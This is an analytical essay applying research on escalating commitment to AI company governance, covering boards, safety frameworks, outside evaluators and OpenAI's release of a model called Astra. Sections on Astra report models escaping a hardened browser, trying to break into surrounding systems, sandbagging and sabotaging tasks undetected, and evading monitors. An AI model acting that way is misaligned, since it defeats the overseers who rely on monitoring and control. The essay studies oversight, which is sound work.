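
| Technique | What participants did or learned | Investment after bad results |
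| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum targets | Wrote down results below which they would change course | Lower |
| Less threatening failure | Received instructions meant to ease their worries about justifying themselves | Lower |
| Judging the process | Learned that others would judge how they made their decisions | Lower |
| Judging the outcome | Learned that others would judge how well their first investment turned out | Higher |
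| Thorough analysis | Outlined the pros and cons of each option before deciding | No clear reduction |
| Decisions as a test of ability | Learned that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | No clear reduction |

It makes intuitive sense that managers escalate less when they are judged on their process rather than the outcome. A manager whose superiors care only about results can look good only if the project recovers, so she may as well keep trying. If they care about how carefully she weighed the evidence, she can look good by stopping.

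But process accountability may not reduce escalation. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not find the effect. They then ran a second experiment that made participants feel more accountable. FORRT's entry for *Deescalation strategies* records the replication as a failure. Judging people on process may still be fairer, since good decisions sometimes turn out badly, but there is no longer much reason to expect it to reduce escalation.

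### Making failure less threatening

If people escalate to protect their self-image, telling them that their first decision was sensible should help. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tried this with 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. In a scenario that the firm's management helped to write, a division had authorised $100,000 to win a client and spent $60,000 of it, but the client now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Spending the last $40,000 would give a 20% chance of getting the full $100,000 back, an expected return of $20,000, so the division should have stopped.

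Half of the participants read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that whoever authorised it had shown good judgement, and others that he had shown poor judgement and that the result could be viewed as a disaster. These are the numbers who chose to spend the last $40,000:

| Who authorised the spending | Judgement praised | Judgement criticised |
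| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Praise had the opposite of its intended effect. Participants who had authorised the spending and then received praise saw less risk in spending more and were the most likely to continue. Barton and colleagues concluded that firms should keep the original managers and present disappointing results in a negative light.

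I wouldn't follow that advice on this evidence.

Participants who received praise were told they could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while those who received criticism were told they had to "accept a loss" of $60,000, so it is unclear whether the praise or the wording made the difference. Everyone in the exercise also had accurate information, but in a real firm that punishes failure, staff may withhold bad news from managers.

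Another way to make failure less threatening is self-affirmation, in which people reflect on something they value about themselves. Niro Sivanathan and colleagues found in 2008 that this reduced escalation when people affirmed a value unrelated to the failing decision, but increased it when they affirmed a relevant quality, such as being good at making decisions. Thinking about her own good judgement gives someone another reason to believe that her first choice was right. This would also explain why praise for good judgement made the engineering managers continue. By the same logic, staff who keep telling a founder that her vision built the company would make her more likely to escalate.

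### Stopping rules for a product launch

In the experiment that most resembles an AI release decision, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, 1997) asked senior executives whether to withdraw a product after its launch had gone wrong. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) used a similar case with slightly different figures.

The participant first decides whether a company should spend $2.5 million on machinery and launch an improved valve for controlling truck emissions. An analyst's report is favourable, so nearly everyone goes ahead. Two years later the valve has won much less of the market than expected because of a production problem that nobody can fix. The market has grown faster than forecast and the sales staff are happy, but the analyst now values the product at much less than the cash the company would certainly get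 by withdrawing it and selling the equipment.

This exercise has a right answer, unlike Staw's. When Boulding, Morgan and Staelin showed the financial information to 20 academic experts, all of them chose to stop. Among the executives, between 45% and 100% continued, depending on the condition. In the control group, against which the researchers measured their remedies, 27 of 41 executives (66%) stopped. The other third may have continued because they had learned from experience not to trust analysts' forecasts.

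The researchers tried five remedies:

- drawing attention to uncertainty and possible bad outcomes
- drawing attention to what else the company could do with the money
- having executives write their own stopping rule at the time of the launch
- having them commit at the launch to a stopping rule that was already written
- giving the later decision to someone new.

Better information did little to reduce escalation, apparently because executives read it in a way that justified the launch. Having executives write their own stopping rules didn't help much, and some ignored the rule they had written. The new decision-maker worked best, slightly better than the ready-made rule. But none of the remedies brought escalation down to the control group's level.

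Perhaps a ready-made rule works better because someone who expects success sets herself a very low bar, or because someone who wrote a rule feels entitled to rewrite it. The experiment didn't test either explanation. Simonson and Staw's participants, by contrast, invested less after setting their own minimum targets. The two results may not conflict, because those participants could invest somewhat less, whereas the executives had to either continue or withdraw.

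Decisions to release an AI model usually resemble the executives' choice more closely, so the experiment with executives is probably the better guide. A company that writes its own safety thresholds is in roughly the same position as the executives who wrote their own rules, though a published threshold is harder to ignore than a private one.

People may find it hardest to follow a stopping rule on the projects that excite them most. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone had managers decide at each stage of a hypothetical project whether to continue, and compared an innovative product with a more routine one. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, the study showed that innovative projects tend to attract strong commitment, which often leads managers to keep funding failures.

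A rule fixed in advance also can't cover every situation. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger and colleagues, 2017) suggests that when circumstances are likely to change unpredictably, people might instead plan to think carefully at the critical moment. Such a plan could supplement a stopping rule but would be a poor substitute, since outlining the pros and cons did not help Simonson and Staw's participants.

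Information may work better when it directs people to particular questions. Pala and colleagues had business students back a discounting strategy for a supermarket chain, told them it was failing, and let them invest up to €1 million more. Some students also received a list of factors the company should monitor, and others a diagram of how those factors affected each other. Students with no aid invested €624,000 on average, those with the list €489,000, and those with the diagram €433,000. The difference between the list and the diagram was not statistically significant, and the list's effect was only marginal. All three groups still invested heavily in the failing strategy.

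### Bringing in a new decision-maker

Replacing the decision-maker should work if people escalate to defend their own choices. This worked fairly well in the product launch experiment, but the results from the engineering firm are less encouraging. Overall, 30 of the 60 participants who had authorised the spending continued it (50%), as did 26 of the 58 who had inherited it (45%). That is a small gain given the disruption of replacing a manager halfway through a project.

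In a 1997 study of 132 California banks over nine years, Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found that turnover among senior managers predicted both how much a bank set aside for loan losses and how much it wrote off in bad loans. We would expect this if the departing managers had been unwilling to give up on loans they had approved.

However, a new executive has another reason to write off bad loans quickly, since she can blame her predecessor and make her own later results look better. The banks with the worst loans may also have been the most likely to lose their executives. In 2002, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley studied changes of decision-maker in commercial lending, and Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that these changes reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

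The benefit may not last either. The first of two experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) found no evidence that the effect was stable over time. The effect could plausibly fade because a successor who approves another round of funding then has her own decision to defend.

A successor may even defend a choice she had no part in. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) adapted Staw's exercise so that participants took over from a student who had backed a division that then did badly. They then divided $10 million between that division and a better one. Participants who first imagined what the student had thought and felt gave his division $5.29 million on average, while those who first tried to be objective gave it $3.87 million.

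In another of their experiments, economics students first wrote about a time they had worked either with others or alone. Those who wrote about working with others gave the failing division $5.45 million, compared with $3.33 million from those who wrote about working alone. The first group also felt worse about themselves after seeing the predecessor's results, as if his failure were partly theirs.

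These experiments were small, with 55 and 33 participants. Even the successors who felt connected only divided the money roughly equally, a mild form of escalation. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about promoting a founder's close colleague, whose connection to her would be much stronger than one created by a few minutes of writing.

A successor's own opinion of the project may matter more than her feelings about her predecessor. Biyalogorsky and colleagues gave the valve exercise to 142 business students and middle managers. In the exercise, some made the launch decision and took charge of the product. Others gave their opinions anonymously to a boss, who made the decision. They then worked on something else for two years before returning to help reassess the product. Excluding the few who had opposed the launch or probably would have, 68 of 130 participants (52%) chose to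 continue.

People who liked the product's prospects at the start gave too much weight to that first impression when the bad news came, whether or not they had decided to launch it. Once the researchers controlled for these beliefs, responsibility for the launch no longer had a statistically significant effect. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, similarly found in two experiments that people who agreed with the first choice but had not made it reinvested about as much as people who had.

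Responsibility may still matter. In Biyalogorsky and colleagues' analysis, its estimated effect was about as large after the adjustment as before, but less precise, so a larger study might have detected it. But both papers suggest that a good replacement is someone who never favoured the project. A deputy who has argued for it for years would bring the same beliefs to the job, even if she never formally approved anything. An outsider would be more impartial but might misunderstand the technology.

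It may sometimes be better to keep the original decision-maker. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, tested the effect of presenting a first investment as a real option, meaning that it buys the chance to continue or stop later, depending on how a particular event turns out. People who first assessed the project this way took later bad news more seriously and escalated less. An original decision-maker who has been watching for a specific sign of failure may recognise it sooner than a newcomer.

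### How Denver backed out of its baggage system

In the early 1990s the city of Denver ordered an automated baggage system for its new airport, in which thousands of small carts would carry luggage along miles of track. The system didn't work in time, and the airport couldn't open without some way to move bags. In a 2000 study, Ramiro Montealegre and Mark Keil divided the city's retreat into four stages.

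The first stage was recognising the problem. The city had already postponed the opening more than once when, in the spring of 1994, reporters watched the system damage bags and scatter their contents during a test. The failure was public, and its cost was easy to calculate, at about $1 million for each further day of delay. In the second stage, the city re-examined its course with the help of an outside consultant who had played no part in the original plan.

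The third stage was a search for alternatives. In August 1994 Mayor Wellington Webb announced that the city would build a conventional system of tugs and carts for about $50 million. Delay was costing $1 million a day, so the conventional system would pay for itself if it let the airport open 50 days sooner. The fourth stage was carrying out the exit. The airport opened in February 1995, sixteen months late, with the automated system serving a single concourse. United Airlines kept using part of it until 2005.

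Denver changed the project instead of cancelling it. Keil and Montealegre's *Cutting Your Losses* counts both as de-escalation. Cutting the system back was probably easier than scrapping it, because the city could open its airport without declaring the whole investment worthless. Denver also de-escalated without replacing its mayor, who had been in office when the city ordered the system.

A single case described in hindsight can't show that other organisations must go through the same four stages, or which stage mattered most. Cheap alternatives and visible costs are at least plausible causes, since each reduced further investment in experiments that Pala and colleagues review. An AI company in trouble might have neither, because the risk from a dangerous model doesn't appear as a daily expense and there may be no conventional product that does the same job.

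### Stopping good projects too early

In most of these experiments, investing less in a failing project counts as success. A technique that made people timid about every project would therefore appear to work well, even though it would also make them abandon good ones.

Barton and colleagues' study contains a hint of this problem. They also asked participants for the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the last $40,000. Since success would return $100,000, the correct answer was 40%. People who had authorised the spending and received praise would accept 29% on average, which is reckless. Those who had received criticism wanted 49%, so they would have turned down some bets worth taking. People who had inherited the project averaged about 40%, but their answers varied widely, and nearly half of them had taken the original bet at 20%.

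A stopping rule can make the same mistake if its threshold is too strict. Suppose a company has 100 projects and can't tell which are good. Continuing would earn $10 million on each of 60 good projects and lose $10 million on each of 40 bad ones. A lenient rule stops 20 bad projects and 3 good ones. A strict rule stops 36 bad projects but also 24 good ones, which leaves the company $50 million worse off than the lenient rule would.

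| Rule | Result if each bad project loses $10 million | Result if each bad project loses $50 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $200 million gain | $1,400 million loss |
| Lenient | $370 million gain | $430 million loss |
| Strict | $320 million gain | $160 million gain |

The lenient rule lets half of the bad projects through, but it is still better if approving a bad project does as much harm as stopping a good one. If approving a bad project does five times as much harm, the strict rule is better, even though it stops 40% of the good ones. How strict a rule should be therefore depends mainly on how bad the worst outcomes are, which escalation experiments can't measure.

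The table below rates each remedy only on how well it reduces escalation:

| Countermeasure | What it is meant to counter | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping rule written by someone else | Moving the standard after bad news | One of the two best remedies in Boulding, Morgan and Staelin | Moderate, but mainly from one experiment |
| Stopping rule written by the decision-maker | Moving the standard after bad news | Helped in Simonson and Staw; did little in Boulding, Morgan and Staelin | Mixed |
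| New decision-maker | Self-justification and earlier beliefs | Helped with the product launch and at banks; little overall difference in Barton and colleagues; mixed in Schultze and Schulz-Hardt | Moderate for a true outsider, weak for a close colleague |
| Judging process instead of outcome | Self-justification | Helped in Simonson and Staw, but a close replication failed | Weak |
| Making failure less threatening | Self-justification | Helped in Simonson and Staw; praise backfired in Barton and colleagues | Contradictory |
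| Self-affirmation | Threat to self-image | Helps if unrelated to the decision, otherwise backfires | Weak |
| More information or analysis | Overlooking bad news | Little effect in two comparisons; a diagram helped students in Pala and colleagues | Weak |
| Treating the first investment as an option | Explaining away bad news | Reduced escalation in Boulding, Guha and Staelin | Promising, but from one paper |
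| Retreating in stages to a cheaper alternative | The cost and embarrassment of stopping | Denver's baggage system | One case |

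## Boards, written thresholds and safety committees at AI companies

In the experiments, escalation fell most when a new person made the decision or when someone else had written the stopping rule. AI companies seem to have both remedies. Most have a board that can replace the chief executive, and the leading developers have published rules for dangerous models. Whether either would restrain a founder depends on who can block a decision, what information those people get, and whether the founder can remove or overrule them.

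### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. Altman was one of six directors and had no block of votes to protect him. On 17 November, four of the others dismissed him: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Their announcement said, without giving examples, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work.

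Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman had his job back within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The directors gave their reasons much later. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He also testified that the board was inexperienced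 and had rushed the process.

OpenAI's account puts less blame on Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. In it, OpenAI said the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also said that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman later called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

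Both accounts describe directors who had stopped trusting their chief executive, but they differ over whether he had earned that distrust. In both, the board dismissed him for reasons other than stopping a particular model, so the episode can't show what would happen if the board tried to stop one.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. The case shows that a legal right to dismiss someone may give a board little power in practice. Besides loyalty, many of the staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. This is structural commitment in Staw and Ross's sense. A board that dismissed a founder over a dangerous release might face the same threat from staff.

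### OpenAI's board after the 2025 recapitalisation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation controls the company because it can appoint and remove the company's directors. However, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

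The main exception is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority to delay a release over safety concerns. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the recapitalisation, OpenAI agreed with them that the committee would stay with the non-profit and could halt a release. Kolter did not join the for-profit company's board, but he could attend its meetings.

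This arrangement is close to the best remedy in the product launch experiment, because people who did not choose the course can block it. But these people depend on managers for most of what they know. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports, which helps only if its members know what to ask for. In late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever blocked a release. The veto may discourage managers from bringing weak cases to the committee even if nobody has seen it used, or it may have no effect.

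### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's safeguard against its founders is a group of trustees who own no shares in the company. Their Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in 2023, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the directors. The trust's appointees were to become a majority of the board over time, and did so in April 2026, so they could outvote Amodei and his sister Daniela, who are both founders and directors, and could in principle replace him.

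Owning no shares protects the trustees' judgement from the profit motive, but belief in the project could still bias them. Trustees choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic, and people who accept the job probably think the company should exist. In the valve experiment, belief in the product biased participants who had liked it but had not launched it.

Timing also limits the trust, because the trustees normally learn of a release decision only afterwards. Dismissing a chief executive can't undo a release, although the prospect of dismissal might make him more careful beforehand.

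Shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. Critics objected that the company had not said how large the majority must be, so outsiders could not tell how secure the trustees were.

The stock market listing that Anthropic was preparing for in 2026 matters to the trust mainly because it would change who could use this override. Selling shares to the public does not in itself take any power from the trustees. If the new shares carry full votes, a founder who wanted to weaken the trust would have to persuade many public shareholders, which makes a quiet change harder. But those shareholders might also want to weaken it after an expensive delay. If the founders keep shares with extra votes, they could supply much of the majority needed to overrule the trustees.

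### Founders who control the votes

At Meta and SpaceX, no internal body can remove the founder against his will. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta's shares but held about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. According to filings from before that deal, Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX and held about 79% of the votes. Directors at either company can object to a release, but the founder can replace them, as Holmes could at Theranos.

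Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and still runs it, but Google bought it in 2014. He answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai can overrule him, and Hassabis has no votes to block the decision. DeepMind spent years asking for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

That separates the decision from the founder most attached to the laboratory, though not from the wish to make money or beat competitors. Pichai might hold back a model that Hassabis was too fond of, or release one that Hassabis wanted to keep testing. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so Pichai does not have the final say either.

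### Safety frameworks as stopping rules

A written rule might still restrain a founder who can't easily be removed. It would have to name a result that requires a halt, and someone other than the founder would have to decide whether that result has occurred. For the rule to keep restraining him, the founder would also have to be unable to rewrite it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
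| Framework | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | *Frontier Safety Framework*, third version (September 2025) |
| What requires a halt | A model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No capability level on its own; Anthropic would delay mainly if it had a clear lead over rivals and saw a serious risk of catastrophe | At a critical capability level, no release until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |
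| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal review bodies |
| Who may amend it | The chief executive or a designee, after advice | The board, after consulting the trust | The company |

OpenAI's chief executive or his designee appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group, even though it is the body that looks most like an independent referee. Members serve for one year and he can reappoint them, so a member who hopes to stay has a reason not to object too often.

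Amendments go through the same process as other decisions. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. The person the Critical threshold is meant to restrain can therefore change it, unless the board steps in.

Ordinary employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations, with limits for sensitive material, and can report suspected violations of the framework. This may be useful when a founder's close colleagues all agree with him, but employees can only raise concerns.

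The wording of a threshold can also delay a halt. OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves AI has two tests, and a model only has to meet one. The first, which OpenAI treats as the early sign, is that the model is a superhuman research scientist. The second is that the model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. If "several" means six, OpenAI could go through about six generations of models before the second test was certain to have been met. An earlier halt would have to rely on the first test, which is much more a matter of judgement.

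### How the promises to pause have changed

The first frameworks made firmer promises. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI's trial framework, published in December 2023 and described as "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023), barred the company from releasing a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk was still "critical". Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, allowed for pausing development if a model neared a dangerous level before the protections were ready, but also allowed other responses.

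The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, dropped the risk scores for models with safeguards in place. Developers had produced these scores by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, which the new version calls a flawed approach. The criticism is reasonable, because a model can refuse to help during a test and still comply when a user phrases the request cleverly. The Safety Advisory Group now judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This probably measures danger better than the score did but works less well as a stopping rule, because people who want to proceed can stretch a judgement more easily than a number.

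The same version dropped persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that society as a whole would have to deal with much of the problem. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat it as a regulatory matter or handle it through its usage rules. In 2026 OpenAI included a related category, harmful manipulation, in the separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote that framework to meet legal requirements and calls its approach there exploratory. When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

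Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but the exception still makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what its rivals release.

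Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Both men have a point, and a rule that a company doesn't intend to follow is worse than an honest one. But Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it withdrew the promise once its models were far closer to the levels at which it might have had to keep it. NASA's "elastic waistband" had stretched at a similar stage. Still, competition explains the change at least as well as attachment does, and Anthropic argued for the change in public, which a founder hiding from bad news would be less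 likely to do.

### How OpenAI applied its Critical rating to Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's Critical threshold. When the company warned on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical, version 2 of its Preparedness Framework described safeguards in detail only for the lower level, High. A critical essay on version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical models. Version 2 said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios, the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

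Read strictly, the rule required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had specified the missing safeguards. Astra had not formally crossed the threshold as of 7 August, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. OpenAI explained that day that it had paused only the work that did not meet its new security controls, and some training and testing of Astra continued.

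OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the missing specification, so work that met them could continue. The wording allows this because the halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which it can do by writing them down. A separate clause requires the safeguards to reduce the risk enough during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, set out what safeguards such a model needs, and concluded that Astra's were sufficient. Outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the safeguards with. Four days before the post, the company had restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra.

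OpenAI did not play down what the model could do. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have blamed contamination and stopped there. OpenAI instead built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

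The case for release had to address both criminals using Astra and Astra acting without authorisation. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. But real attempts aren't independent, and Astra has other protections, such as filters and account bans.

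OpenAI also held back part of the product, a middle option between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue would widen access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, so OpenAI was willing to inconvenience paying customers.

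OpenAI built a test for unauthorised action, modelled on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

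The second result is hard to interpret because Astra was also harder to monitor, as OpenAI disclosed on release day. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating details in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes sabotaged tasks without the monitors catching it.

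Fewer flags can mean fewer violations or fewer detections. Suppose Sol had committed 100 violations and monitors caught 90% of them, while Astra committed 75 and monitors caught 60%. Flags would fall by half, from 90 to 45, while violations fell by only a quarter. OpenAI replied that Astra had evaded monitors mainly when told to, and that the company's other tests showed a better-behaved model. OpenAI may well be right, but monitoring was supposed to be a backup in case the model misbehaved, and it had become weaker for the model where it was most needed.

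OpenAI did leave a record that others can examine. Its system card (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September and gives Astra's results on the new versions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also calls for OpenAI to document why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If these conditions were public, they would work as a stopping rule for a model already on sale.

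OpenAI probably complied with its framework, if the framework is read in OpenAI's favour. Altman, or someone he designated, had the power both to make the final decision and to decide what the rule required. An impartial panel might have approved Astra on this evidence, but the framework did not provide for one.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

In mid-August of that year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over this work, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead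 of a stock market listing.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for each kind of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The outlet admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) covered the same account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

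The two sides seem to agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but they disagree over whether those people still form a team. The disagreement matters because some dangers combine risks that different people handle. Astra's skill at hacking, for example, is more worrying because the model can sometimes evade its monitors. Specialists who each study one risk could miss that combination, while a head of safety who sees all their work might catch it.

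The reorganisation did not change who could stop a release, but it could have changed what information reached them. There is some evidence that senior leaders still heard bad news afterwards. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns, and Jain publicly defended the delay.

### Which checks could stop an attached founder

| Check | Power to stop a release | What its members see | Whether the founder can get round it |
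| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | None; it advises | Test results and safeguard reports | Yes; he appoints the members and can overrule them |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Mostly what managers report | Not directly |
| OpenAI Foundation board | Can reverse decisions and replace the company's directors | Mostly what managers report | Not alone, but staff and investors helped him return in 2023 |
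| Anthropic's trust | Indirect, through the directors it elects | Usually learns after the decision | Only with a large majority of shareholders |
| Alphabet's management, over Google DeepMind | Can overrule Hassabis | Whatever it asks for | No |
| Directors at Meta and SpaceX | Can object | Mostly what managers report | Yes; he can replace them |

Alphabet's control over Hassabis is the most secure of these checks but has the least to do with safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to combining independence from the founder with a direct veto. Its weakness is that it applies a rule Altman can amend and relies on evidence his staff prepare.

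OpenAI could fix part of this with little extra work while it rewrites the framework. If the committee alone could change the Critical threshold or decide what safeguards would satisfy it, Altman would still run the company and propose each release, but he would no longer set the standard that the release had to meet. The committee would have to publish that standard before seeing a model's results, because its members can persuade themselves to approve a launch too.

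## Outside evaluators, auditors and the law

Escalation research suggests that a failing project is best judged by someone who never favoured it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting such people in as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. Unlike the new decision-makers in escalation experiments, these evaluators can only advise.

An outsider's usefulness depends on access to evidence, independence from the company, freedom to publish, and authority to stop a project. The federal inspectors at Theranos had all four, because they could arrive unannounced, they worked for the government, their findings became public, and their agency could revoke the laboratory's licence. No outsider has all four at an American AI company.

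### What outsiders have noticed

In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

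The miscounted answer may have been a simple mistake. But METR checked the argument, and people who like a conclusion have little reason to do that.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a subtler case. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions were accurate, but Anthropic published the more reassuring one.

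Access during development matters because some dangers appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier. Apollo does external evaluations, so it has an interest in the argument, but the attack did begin in a closed test rather than in a released product. Outsiders can also examine the safeguards around a model. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

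### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would have employee-like access and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

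Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the first major report under such an arrangement, which came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

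METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern, and METR had the right to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. But METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that another expert might have interpreted differently.

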